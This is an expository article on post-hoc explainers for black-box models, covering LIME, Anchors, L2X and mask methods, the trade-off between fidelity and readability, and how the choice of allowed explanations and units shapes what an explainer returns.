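# Choosing the interpretable domain: how post-hoc explainers trade fidelity to a black-box model against readability

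## Black-box models, explainers and the set of allowed explanations

In machine learning, a black box is a trained model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a label or a score without showing how it got there. The owner may keep the workings secret, or they may be open to inspection but too hard to understand because they are a very long list of learned numbers. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, use the term for both cases, and they include old software and hand-written expert systems along with neural networks. They assume that an outsider can query the black box as often as necessary and record its outputs.

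A post-hoc explainer is a procedure that people run on such a model after its training. It returns something a person can read, for example a few weighted features, a rule, a small decision tree or a sentence. The model itself stays as it was. (One can also train a readable model from the start, but that is a separate problem.)

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, show how an explainer can reveal a problem that can't be seen from a model's accuracy alone. They looked at a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and gets 94% of unseen posts right. Their explainer, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), showed that the classifier's predictions rested on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples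 were in the atheism class.

LIME and many other explainers fit a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the black box's outputs, and show all or part of it as the explanation. A surrogate describes only the black box's behaviour. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* that several surrogates can agree with the black box on every observed case while relying on different logic, so perfect agreement doesn't show how the black box reaches its answers.

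A global explanation describes what the model does with any input. A local explanation covers one decision and only has to hold for inputs close to the one in question. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues state the assumption behind local methods, which is that the boundary between "yes" and "no" is likely to be simple near any single input, even if it is very complicated over all possible inputs. This assumption can fail, and Ribeiro and his co-authors concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input being explained. A local explanation also doesn't describe the whole model, since a feature that decides one case can be unimportant overall.

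Fidelity is the usual term for how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the black box's on a stated set of inputs. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth. If a lender's model rejects applicants who would have repaid, a faithful surrogate rejects them too. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) note in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that both are calculated the same way, except that fidelity uses the black box's predictions in place of the true answers.

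Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They do this mechanically, adding up the effect that the explanation assigns to each feature and checking the totals on unseen data. They acknowledge that this tests whether an explanation is informative, not whether anyone can understand it.

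That second property is much harder to measure, and most work measures size instead. Complexity then means the depth of a tree, the number of rules, the number of conditions in a rule or the number of features with a non-zero weight. The 2018 survey calls this a rough approximation, and reports that none of the work it covers ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also think that readability depends on the reader. A machine learning practitioner may manage a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while a layperson would, in their view, prefer a short list of weighted features.

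A small explanation isn't worth much without fidelity to the model, though. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged versions scored better than the intact ones on complexity and sparseness, two standard measures that reward simplicity.

### One refusal, explained three ways

An example from Guidotti and colleagues shows the conflict between fidelity and readability. A 22-year-old with no job and no car applies for a loan of 10,000, and the black-box model rejects the application.

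Suppose the lender may give one feature as the reason, and gives age: the applicant is 25 or under. Anyone can follow that. It also suggests that the applicant should wait until 26 and ask again. But the example comes with counterfactual rules, which list the smallest sets of changes that would turn the refusal into a grant, and neither of them changes age alone. The applicant must be over 25 and also ask for no more than 5,000, or else have both a job as a clerk and a car. So the one-feature reason is true as far as it goes, and the applicant who acts on it will probably get a second refusal. ("Probably", because these rules come from the surrogate, and the black box could disagree.)

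A rule with three conditions does better: if the applicant is 25 or under, has no job and wants more than 5,000, the loan is denied. This is still short enough to read over the telephone, but it omits car ownership, which is part of one way to get the loan. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues therefore present the rule and the counterfactuals together as one explanation.

The lender could also hand over a decision tree that imitates the model for every applicant. A tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Even the small tree that the same researchers draw for a similar lender, with questions only about age, job and income, has four separate routes to "grant". A tree twelve questions deep, with two answers to each, can have 4,096 endings, of which our applicant needs only one.

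A large tree that explains the black box for everyone (a global tree) can be less faithful to it than small trees grown around one person at a time (local trees). Guidotti and colleagues compared the two using several kinds of black box. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the global tree was 6 levels deep and scored 0.57 for fidelity, where 1 is perfect, while the local trees averaged about 5 levels and scored 0.99. On records from COMPAS, a system that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending, the global tree was 12 levels deep and scored 0.94, while the local trees averaged fewer than 5 levels and scored 0.99.

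These scores somewhat overstate the local trees' advantage. The researchers scored each tree on the same cases they had grown it from, and a local tree's cases are easier to fit because they all lie around one person. A fairer comparison is how often the tree gives that person the same answer as the black box. On the German data, the local trees did so 93% of the time and the global tree 88%, a much smaller gap. Still, the global tree, though deeper, was no more faithful by either measure. Extra size helps when the task stays fixed, but the global tree had to cover all applicants instead of one.

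Beyond trees, the explanation could be the model itself, which has perfect fidelity by definition. Ribeiro and his co-authors remark that often only this complete description would be completely faithful. The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered whether such a description counts as an explanation. Its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and it could be appropriate to say to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to asking for counterfactuals.

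### What fixes the set

An explainer searches a set of candidate explanations and returns one of them, so it can never return an explanation outside that set, however long it searches. This limit is obvious, but it causes real problems.

LIME explains an image classifier by dividing the picture into patches and giving each patch a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the presence or absence of patches cannot express a brown tint over the whole picture, so LIME cannot explain a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". The user would presumably still receive some weighted patches, and might well believe the explanation.

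In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a tiny network by hand to separate slow waves, around 1 cycle per second, from faster ones, around 4. They therefore knew in advance what a correct explanation should show. They explained the same network and waves in two ways using Integrated Gradients, a standard technique that divides a model's output among the parts of its input. With moments in time as the parts, the result marked points at regular intervals along the wave, which were hard to interpret. With frequencies as the parts, it marked the 1-cycle component for a slow wave and the 4-cycle component for a fast one, which is what the network responds to.

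The units an explanation may mention, the form that combines them, and a limit on the explanation's size determine the set of candidates. For the loan, the units might be statements such as "aged 25 or under" or "asks for more than 5,000". If the units leave out the amount requested, the candidates won't include the three-condition rule.

The form of an explanation determines how its units combine. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, contrast a linear surrogate, which gives each feature a positive or negative influence, with a tree, which gives logical conditions. They recommend that the designer choose between forms based on what the reader wants to know, such as "why class A?" or "why class A and not B?".

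The size limit is easiest to see in a simple setting. In the problem that *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) poses, every feature is a yes-or-no statement, an explanation is a set of at most k of them, and the explainer searches for the set with the smallest error against the black box. If the statements for our applicant are "young", "jobless", "carless" and "asking for a lot", then k = 1 allows five explanations, counting the empty set. Raising k to 3 allows fifteen, including "young, jobless, asking for a lot", which no search could have found with k = 1.

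A limit can also be provably too tight. Müller and colleagues require their surrogate, a collection of rules, to agree with the black box on every case seen so far, and they begin with at most three features per rule. Sometimes the black box labels two cases differently even though they have the same values for the selected features, so no rule over those features can be right about both. Their algorithm then raises the limit k by one and rebuilds the surrogate from scratch. If raising k never helps, the method that selected the features is the likely cause. The same problem would arise if we explained the loan using only age, because no rule based on age alone can be right about two 22-year-olds when one has a loan and the other doesn't.

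US credit regulation makes all three choices for real lenders. Under the official interpretation from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, the units are factors that the creditor actually considered or scored, and the reasons for a denial must describe them accurately. The form is a list of principal reasons, such as "length of residence", and the creditor need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulation doesn't specify how many reasons to give, but according to the interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help. A lender could meet this standard without disclosing either threshold in the loan rule, including the 5,000 cutoff.

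### Three meanings of "interpretable domain"

Researchers have a name for what the explainer may draw on, "interpretable domain", but they don't agree on what it refers to.

The oldest of the three uses is in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), which defines an explanation as a collection of features of the interpretable domain that contributed to a decision. The domain is the space those features belong to. Images and texts qualify because a person can look at them or read them. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model, do not qualify, and neither do undocumented input features. In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) list this definition beside a nearly identical one by Vilone and Longo (2020), in a table of a dozen or so competing definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation".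 They complain that each new contribution seems to bring its own vocabulary, which makes methods hard to compare.

Sokol and colleagues use "interpretable domain" to mean a recoded version of the input, written X′. This is typically a row of ones and zeros recording which words or image patches are present. Montavon and colleagues used the phrase in a similar sense in 2017, but they could often use the model's own input unchanged, whereas someone has to construct X′.

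For Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, the "human-interpretable domain" is a set E of whole explanations. Each explanation is a rule about loan applications, together with its counterfactuals, whereas a member of X′ is a single version of the application, such as one in which the applicant is young, jobless and carless and the amount is large.

From here on, "interpretable domain" has the last of these meanings, the set E of all explanations an explainer may return. The recoded input is called the "interpretable representation", Ribeiro's term. I prefer E because the other two senses cover only the units. Two explainers can share the same X′ but offer very different explanations if one returns five weights and the other a tree. In the original paper, E has no explicit size limit, and the need for user-chosen limits is described as a weakness of rival methods. Here, E includes a limit so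 that the term covers all three choices.

The older usage has itself been moving in this direction. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), including Montavon and Müller, object that existing methods typically assume input features are already interpretable. Their own approach has the designer supply a "dictionary" of meaningful elements, and they say this choice directly governs what the explanations can express.

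If an explanation depends this much on the choice, users should know what was chosen. Müller and colleagues ask designers to document the class of surrogates they allowed, the concessions to readability that shaped it, and how those concessions limit what it can express. Without such a record, someone who reads "25 or under, no job, more than 5,000" cannot tell whether the car was left out because it made no difference or because the explainer allowed only three conditions.

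## Explanation as a constrained optimisation problem

Once a designer has fixed the set of allowed explanations, the explainer still has to pick one for the case at hand. Most explainers treat this as an optimisation problem, scoring every candidate and looking for the best one. The score has to account for both fidelity and complexity. To control complexity, a designer can either add a penalty that grows with the size of the explanation or set a limit and rule out anything larger. These two methods can produce different explanations of the same decision, even though they look equivalent.

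### LIME's objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's explanation of an input x as

argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

"Argmin" means the candidate that makes the expression smallest. f is the black box; for a classifier, f(x) is the probability it assigns to one class. G is the set of candidates, for example all linear models over a set of words, and g is one member of it. πₓ defines the neighbourhood of x by giving every other input z a weight, which is higher the closer z is to x. L, the loss, measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω measures the complexity of g.

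To calculate L, LIME makes many variations of x (5,000 in one of the paper's examples). For a text it removes words at random, and for an image it greys out patches. It then runs the black box on each variation and compares the output with the surrogate's. The loss is the sum of the squared differences, each weighted by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variation at distance σ therefore counts 37% as much as x, and one at distance 2σ less than 2% as much.

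Because of the plus sign, the formula seems to trade fidelity against simplicity, so that a large enough gain in one could make up for a loss in the other. LIME doesn't actually do this. Its Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K words and infinite for anything larger, and no improvement in fidelity can make up for an infinite penalty. In effect Ribeiro and colleagues use a limit, and they could have written the problem as

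argmax over g in G of fidelity(f, g, πₓ), subject to Ω(g) ≤ k

where "argmax" means the candidate with the largest value and Ω now simply counts the words.

Minimising loss (argmin) and maximising fidelity (argmax) give the same surrogate as long as fidelity always falls when loss rises. If fidelity is 1 − L, for example, a surrogate with a loss of 0.10 has a fidelity of 0.90 and one with a loss of 0.28 has a fidelity of 0.72, so the first is best on both measures. The results can differ if loss and fidelity measure different things. For instance, the surrogate with the lowest squared error won't necessarily match the most labels.

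### Penalties and limits

In an invented case, the best surrogate with one feature has an error of 0.30, the best with two has 0.28, the best with three has 0.10, and the best with four has 0.09. A designer adds a penalty λ (lambda) to the error for each feature and picks the surrogate with the lowest total.

| Features | Error | Total at λ = 0.005 | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
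| 1 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 0.35 | 0.45 (lowest) |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.290 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.25 (lowest) | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.110 (lowest) | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The fourth feature reduces the error by only 0.01, so adding it lowers the penalised error only if λ is below 0.01. Going from one feature to three reduces the error by 0.20 and adds 2λ to the penalty, so three features are better than one if λ is below 0.10. The penalised error is therefore lowest with four features when λ is below 0.01, three when λ is between 0.01 and 0.10, and one when λ is above 0.10.

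No value of λ selects the two-feature surrogate, because it would beat the one-feature surrogate only if λ were below 0.02 and the three-feature surrogate only if λ were above 0.18. With a limit of k = 2, however, the two-feature surrogate is selected because 0.28 is less than 0.30.

A graph of error against number of features shows why. A straight line from the one-feature point to the three-feature point passes through 0.20 at two features, but the actual error there is 0.28, above the line. A penalty proportional to size can never select a point above such a line. Yet all four surrogates are on the Pareto front, meaning no alternative to any of them is at least as good on both error and size and better on one.

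Any surrogate that can be found with a penalty can also be found with some limit. Suppose a three-feature surrogate has the lowest total for some λ. No surrogate with three features or fewer can have a smaller error, because its total would then be lower still. The three-feature surrogate is therefore also the best choice under a limit of k = 3.

There seems to be little reason to want the two-feature surrogate, since the second feature hardly reduces the error. A limit, however, can add features that hardly help. With k = 4, it returns a fourth feature that reduces the error by only 0.01. But a penalty requires someone to decide how much error a feature is worth, and it is hard to see how a lender or a doctor would decide that. The answer also depends on the scale of the loss. If the designer squares the errors in the table, λ = 0.05 selects one feature instead of three, while the choice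 under any given limit stays the same.

A penalty also makes an explanation's length hard to predict. If the errors for a second applicant were 0.30, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12, then λ = 0.05 would select four features for her and three for the first applicant. A lender with room for only three reasons on its refusal letter therefore needs a limit on the number of features.

Vidal and Ferry (2026) mention in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that several studies of sparse regression replace the limit with a penalty on the number of features. As the example shows, this can change the answer.

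### Masks on images

The same difficulty arose in work on image classifiers. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) defines an explanation as a rule that predicts how the black box will respond to certain inputs. For a network that detects robins, one such rule is "the output is yes exactly when the picture contains a robin". Another is "rotating the picture doesn't change the output". Both can be wrong for some pictures, and a rule's loss can be measured by how often its predictions fail.

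If an explanation is a predictor, a computer can learn it from data like any other predictor. Fong and Vedaldi choose the rule Q from a pool of possible rules that minimises

λR(Q) + the average loss of Q over n sampled inputs

where R is a regulariser, a term that favours some rules over others whatever the data. It is there to favour simple rules and to help the chosen rule hold beyond the n samples. But simplicity and fidelity aren't always enough. The rule "rotating the picture by up to θ degrees doesn't change the output" is perfectly faithful when θ is zero, and says nothing. For rules like this they set R to −θ, so that the search prefers the largest angle for which the rule still roughly holds.

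"Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation" explains the classification of a single picture by searching for a mask that assigns each pixel a value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept). "Deleting" a region means blurring it or replacing it with noise or a flat colour. In the deletion game, the search minimises λ times the deleted area plus the network's score for the class, to find a small region whose removal makes the network stop recognising the object. In the preservation game, it minimises λ times the kept area minus the score, to find a small region that is enough by itself for the network to recognise the object. The two games can select different regions. If a picture shows two robins, the deletion game probably has to delete both, while the preservation game may need to keep only one.

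Here the mask itself is the explanation, with no surrogate model, and the network's own score measures how good it is. Neural networks respond strangely to certain unnatural patterns, and when any mask was allowed, the search tended to find one that produced such a pattern. For a picture of a cup, it added swirls along the rim, and for a picture of a pole, it put sharp artefacts in the sky without changing the pole. Both masks lowered the score, as the objective required, but they only show how the network reacts to pictures it would almost never be given.

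Fong and Vedaldi dealt with this by restricting the masks. They learned the mask at a low resolution (28 by 28 for one network) and enlarged it, added a second penalty for irregular shapes, and averaged the score over small random shifts of the picture. So a larger set of candidates isn't always better, even for fidelity, if the extra candidates only exploit the score.

The objective now had two penalties, each with its own weight. Two years later, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected that the network's response, the mask's area and its smoothness are "not commensurate". Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. They therefore fixed the area in advance:

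m(a) = argmax, over smooth masks m that keep a fraction a of the picture, of the network's score

They computed such masks for six areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, and chose the smallest area at which the score reached a set threshold, such as the score for the whole picture. They call the mask with that area extremal. For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole picture.

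An extremal mask also shows that no smaller mask reaches the threshold, provided the search found the best mask at every smaller area. The gradient-based search used to find the mask can't guarantee that.

Fong and colleagues return to a penalty to enforce the area. They sort the mask's values, compare them with a list that has the right number of zeros and ones, and multiply the mismatch by a weight as large as the computer's arithmetic allows. At that size, the exact weight has little effect on the resulting mask, and the penalty acts as a limit on the area, as LIME's infinite Ω does on complexity.

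### The most informative k features

Methods that limit the size of an explanation do not all measure fidelity by prediction error. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces L2X, which looks for the k features that have the most mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. L2X returns exactly k features for each input, and the user chooses k.

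They prove that the ideal choice for an input x is the set S that minimises the expected value of

log(1 / P(Y given the features in S))

where Y is the model's output for x. This quantity measures surprise. Suppose that the model rejects a loan application. If someone who knows only the age and the amount would give rejection a probability of 0.9, the surprise is 0.11. If the two features leave the odds even, it is 0.69. The best k features are those that make the model's output least surprising.

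Nobody can calculate P exactly for a typical black box, so L2X trains a network to estimate it. This network receives the selected features, with all the others set to zero, and learns to predict the black box's output. A selector network learns at the same time which features to pass on. Choosing exactly k features is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so during training L2X replaces it with k soft, random choices. After training, a single pass through the selector ranks the features for a new input, and the top k are the explanation, whereas LIME has to query the black box thousands of times for each explanation.

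*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X's second network, which the user never sees, is a surrogate trained to match the original model. For a classifier, the mutual-information description is correct only if this network outputs the true class probabilities given the selected features. If it approximates them poorly, L2X selects the k features most useful to a poor predictor, which may not be the most informative ones.

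### Fidelity as the constraint

It is also possible to put the limit on fidelity and optimise something else. Anchors, a method that LIME's three inventors introduced in 2018, explains a decision with an if-then rule. A rule's precision is the proportion of the inputs it covers for which the black box gives the same answer as for x. Its coverage is the proportion of all inputs that it applies to. Among the rules whose precision is above a threshold τ (with high probability, since the method has to estimate precision from samples), Anchors aims for the one with the widest coverage:

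argmax over rules A of coverage(A), subject to precision(A) ≥ τ

For our loan applicant, suppose that "aged 25 or under" leads to rejection 80% of the time and that adding "no job" and "wants more than 5,000" raises the rate to 97%. With τ = 0.95, only the longer rule qualifies. Adding a condition can never widen a rule's coverage, so the objective tends to favour short rules, but it doesn't cap their length. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) observe in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that the threshold is always achievable, because a rule that lists every feature of x has a precision of 1. If the black box behaves erratically around x, the user may get a long rule.

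*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) also prioritises fidelity. It defines an explanation as a model whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss achieved by any model in the candidate class, and whose complexity is at most κ. The definition applies to either a single neighbourhood or the whole range of inputs.

Unlike the earlier objectives, this one may have no solution. In the invented example, the lowest error is 0.09. With ε = 0.02, only the surrogates with three and four features are within that margin of it, so if κ = 2, the decision has no explanation. A search limited to two features would have returned the surrogate with an error of 0.28 and left the user to notice how large the error was. I think returning no explanation is more honest, although a lender who is legally obliged to give reasons has little use for that result. The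 result also depends on the candidate class. If the class contains only surrogates with one or two features, the lowest error is 0.28, and both surrogates pass.

### Why the search is hard

A picture with 30 patches has 142,506 possible subsets of five patches. If the black box takes a second per picture, trying them all takes about 40 hours. A table with 1,652 yes-or-no features, the largest that Koriche and colleagues tested, has about 100 trillion subsets of five features. Choosing the best subset of features is NP-hard even for ordinary linear regression, so nobody expects to find a method that is both exact and fast in every case.

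Scoring a single candidate can also be hard. Computing a rule's precision exactly requires counting the black box's answers over all the inputs the rule covers, and the number of inputs doubles with each yes-or-no feature the rule leaves open. Finding the best short rule for a neural network combines both difficulties and is NP^PP-hard. Such problems are thought to be much harder than NP-hard ones. In practice, explainers estimate the score from a sample of inputs, which avoids the full count, but they still have to choose the features.

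The simplest approach is greedy selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. If adding a feature never lowers the score and the gains always diminish (a monotone submodular function), greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score.

Greedy search can fail completely when features matter only in combination. Chen and colleagues test such a case, where the label depends on the product of two numbers. Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing either one first. Anchors reduces this risk with a beam search, which keeps several partial rules at each step (ten in the comparison below) instead of one, but it is not guaranteed to find the best rule either.

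In *Streaming Weak Submodularity*, Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues (2017) explain an image's classification by searching for the set of at most k patches that, shown alone, gives the highest score for the class. Their greedy method, STREAK, goes through the patches once in random order and keeps each one that raises the score by more than a threshold. It tries several thresholds in parallel and returns the best result. With up to 30 patches and k = 5, STREAK ran about ten times faster than LIME on a flower classifier, and its example explanations looked about as good as LIME's.

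The paper also proves that STREAK achieves a guaranteed fraction of the best score when returns diminish only approximately. A number γ measures how close the score comes to truly diminishing returns. The gains from adding features separately must sum to at least γ times the gain from adding them together. For the product of two numbers, γ is 0. For truly diminishing returns, γ is 1, and even then the guaranteed fraction is less than 2%. Elenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose and that the image score doesn't generally meet the conditions, since adding a patch can lower it. The case for using STREAK on images therefore rests on its speed and on how the example explanations look.

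LIME replaces the hard problem with a convex relaxation, a similar problem in which any local minimum is also a global one. The Lasso method penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of limiting the number of non-zero weights, and this penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. LIME adjusts the strength of the penalty to select K features, discards the shrunken weights, and fits new ones to the selected features by least squares. The selected features are often sensible, but they may not be the best K.

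An exact solver gives every feature a yes-or-no variable and searches through the combinations. It can discard large groups of combinations at once by proving that none could beat the best one found so far. Vidal and Ferry report that leading solvers of this type have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware. They also cite work from 2016 that found provably optimal sparse regressions with hundreds to a few thousand features.

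*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* uses a constraint solver to find a rule with at most k features. In addition to the variables for the features, the solver has one for each sampled input, which records whether the rule gets that input wrong, and it minimises the number of errors. The rule has to predict the black box's answer for x wherever its conditions hold and the opposite answer everywhere else. This is stricter than necessary, since someone who reads "young, jobless, asking for a lot: denied" doesn't assume that everyone else gets a loan. But it allows a proof that, averaged over the inputs to be explained, a rule's error among the cases it covers is no greater than its total error. For k = 5, 60 features and a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 4,800 samples.

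The experiments used 1,000 samples, 25 datasets and k = 5. The solver's rules had a lower error than those from Anchors on every dataset. Their error was below 0.20 on 20 datasets, while the Anchors errors ranged from 0.28 to 0.97. Some of that gap arose because Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a different label from the one the black box had given. Anchors took less than a second per explanation, while the solver used its full one-minute limit on 16 of the datasets. A faster version, which counted only the inputs that the rule wrongly covers, often finished within a few seconds and still beat Anchors on 24 datasets.

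### Probabilistic Linear Explanations

Koriche and colleagues, three of the four researchers behind that solver, have extended the approach from rules to weighted features. Their method, unlike LIME, requires the surrogate to match the black box's output exactly for the case it explains. They call this requirement anchoring, though it is unrelated to the Anchors method. In their example, a customer's interest rate is 8%. The surrogate subtracts 3 points for her low debt and adds 11 for her short credit history, which gives the same 8%.

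They also distinguish two kinds of error. The fidelity error is the surrogate's average squared error over the neighbourhood. The relevance error measures how much the black box's output varies among inputs that are indistinguishable from x under the explanation. Unless some weights cancel out, these are the inputs that share the features in the explanation. If an explanation lists high income and low debt, and 2% of other applicants with both get a different decision, the relevance error is 0.02. The relevance error is closer to what the customer wants to know, but it is the NP^PP-hard quantity, so they minimise the fidelity error and prove that it limits the relevance error.

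Each yes-or-no feature in the neighbourhood keeps its value with a fixed probability, 0.73 at the standard setting. An input therefore matches x on five given features with a probability of 0.73 to the fifth power, or about 0.21. An anchored surrogate always outputs f(x) for these matching inputs, so its error on them is the relevance error. Since they make up about 21% of the neighbourhood, the average error among them is at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8, times the average error over the whole neighbourhood. Without anchoring, the surrogate's output for these inputs isn't f(x), so the argument doesn't work.

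The experiment covered 16 public datasets, eight with yes-or-no outputs and eight with numerical ones. The black boxes were neural networks, and the researchers explained ten cases from each dataset, for a total of 160 tasks. Every explainer used 5,000 sampled inputs and, if it accepted a limit, k = 5. The researchers solved their own problem with an exact solver, limited to two minutes, and with iterative hard thresholding, which repeatedly improves the weights a little, keeps the best five, and adjusts them so that the surrogate is anchored again. They compared both approaches with LIME and with MAPLE, another method that fits linear surrogates.

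Both of their methods and LIME returned exactly five non-zero weights in every task. MAPLE doesn't limit the number of non-zero weights, and returned from one to an average of about 600, depending on the dataset. The researchers also tried a convex relaxation of their problem, which limited the sum of the absolute weights to five. It returned between 13 and about 1,400 non-zero weights, so it could not by itself replace a limit on the number of features.

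In each of the 160 tasks, LIME's surrogate model failed to reproduce the black box's output for the explained case. The average gap between the two outputs ranged from 0.026 to 0.783, depending on the dataset, on a scale from −1 to 1. In seven of the 80 yes-or-no tasks, the gap was more than 1, which is large enough to give the surrogate's output the opposite sign from the black box's.

The two kinds of error gave opposite rankings:

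| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Postoperative | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |

LIME usually had the lower fidelity error. When the exact solver finishes, it has found the best anchored five-feature surrogate, so LIME can beat it only by using an unanchored surrogate, not by searching better. Across tasks, LIME's advantage correlated closely with the size of its gap at x (r = 0.92). Including unanchored surrogates allows a better fit because there are more candidates, but the extra candidates all misstate the prediction they are supposed to explain.

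LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, and its error was typically 1.3 times as large. With only ten cases per dataset, the individual differences are noisy. On Postoperative, for example, LIME's relevance error of 0.142 had a standard deviation of 0.207. But the consistency across datasets is harder to attribute to chance. Relevance is the researchers' own criterion, and LIME wasn't designed to minimise relevance error. Still, the result suggests that LIME's five features often determine the black box's answer less firmly than five others would have.

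On the four datasets where the researchers varied the number of samples, their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had even with 100,000.

Exact search was feasible only for small problems. The solver proved that its answer was the best possible in all 100 tasks with up to 69 yes-or-no features, but in only two of the 60 with 149 or more. Iterative hard thresholding can't prove that a particular answer is the best possible, but its fidelity error matched the solver's to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 datasets and was at most 6% higher on the rest. It never took longer than 0.15 seconds.

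## Choosing the units an explanation may mention

The searches described above all start from a list of features, words or patches. Someone has to draw up that list, and different lists can lead to different explanations of the same decision.

### From an input to ones and zeros

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, describe how an explainer converts an input x to the row of ones and zeros, x′, and back. The review "The staff were not helpful" has five words, so it becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The explainer then changes some of the ones to zeros, which removes those words, and maps the altered row back to an input that the black box can process. The row 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 becomes "The staff were helpful". If the black box's score for "negative review" drops whenever the fourth position is zero, the surrogate gives "not" a large weight.

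For a photograph, the units are usually superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

Numbers in a table have no natural parts, so LIME cuts each numerical feature into ranges. A position is 1 if a value lies in the same range as the value for the case being explained, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the ranges for age are 25 or under, 26 to 40, and over 40. When LIME explains the decision about our 22-year-old loan applicant, a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old both get a 0 for age. The surrogate has the same input for age in both cases, even if the black box would accept one applicant and reject the other.

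Mapping a row back to an input is also harder for tables. If the rules for removing parts are fixed, a row for a text or image corresponds to exactly one altered text or image. In a table, a 0 for age could mean any age over 25, so LIME picks a range at random and then draws a value from it, using a bell curve cut off at the ends of the range. Sokol and colleagues identify this step as a source of unnecessary randomness in LIME's explanations. They point out that with tables one can instead generate complete applicants first and recode them afterwards, so nothing has to be mapped back. The generated applicants then have to be close to the real one, because the recoding no longer keeps the sample local.

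### What "switched off" can mean

Deleting a word is simple because text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths. But an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so an explainer that removes a patch has to replace it with something. LIME usually uses the patch's average colour.

Sokol and Flach compared ways of hiding parts of a photo that a network labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%. They divided the photo into 11 patches and hid ten of them. When they painted the ten patches black, the probability fell to 15%. When they gave each patch a random colour, it fell to 56%, probably because the outlines of the patches still showed the shape of the dog. When they filled each patch with its average colour, it fell only to 78%, since the result was a blurred copy of the photo that the network could still recognise. An explainer that hides patches with average colours will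 tend to rate few of them as important.

They then ran a larger test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, dividing each picture into between 5 and 40 patches and hiding random selections of them. Filling each hidden patch with its average colour removed less information than any other fill, and the gap widened as the patches got smaller, since a small patch is often nearly one colour already. The other fills, including black, white, red and pink, gave almost the same results as one another. These results are averages over many pictures, though, and a particular classifier might still associate a blue patch with sky or water.

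These results led Sokol and Flach to question a well-known demonstration of LIME, in which Ribeiro and his co-authors showed people explanations of a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. A patch of snow filled with its average colour is off-white and still looks like snow. Hiding the snow this way may therefore have barely changed the prediction, in which case LIME couldn't have measured the snow's influence properly.

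A more realistic option is inpainting, where a second network fills the gap with something plausible. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) decided against it in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, giving the example of an inpainting network that adds a car whenever it is shown a traffic light. If the explainer hides a car and the prediction stays the same, the car may have been irrelevant, or the inpainting network may have put it back. Kolek and colleagues instead use random noise with the same average and spread as the image's own values, and accept that the altered pictures look nothing like real ones.

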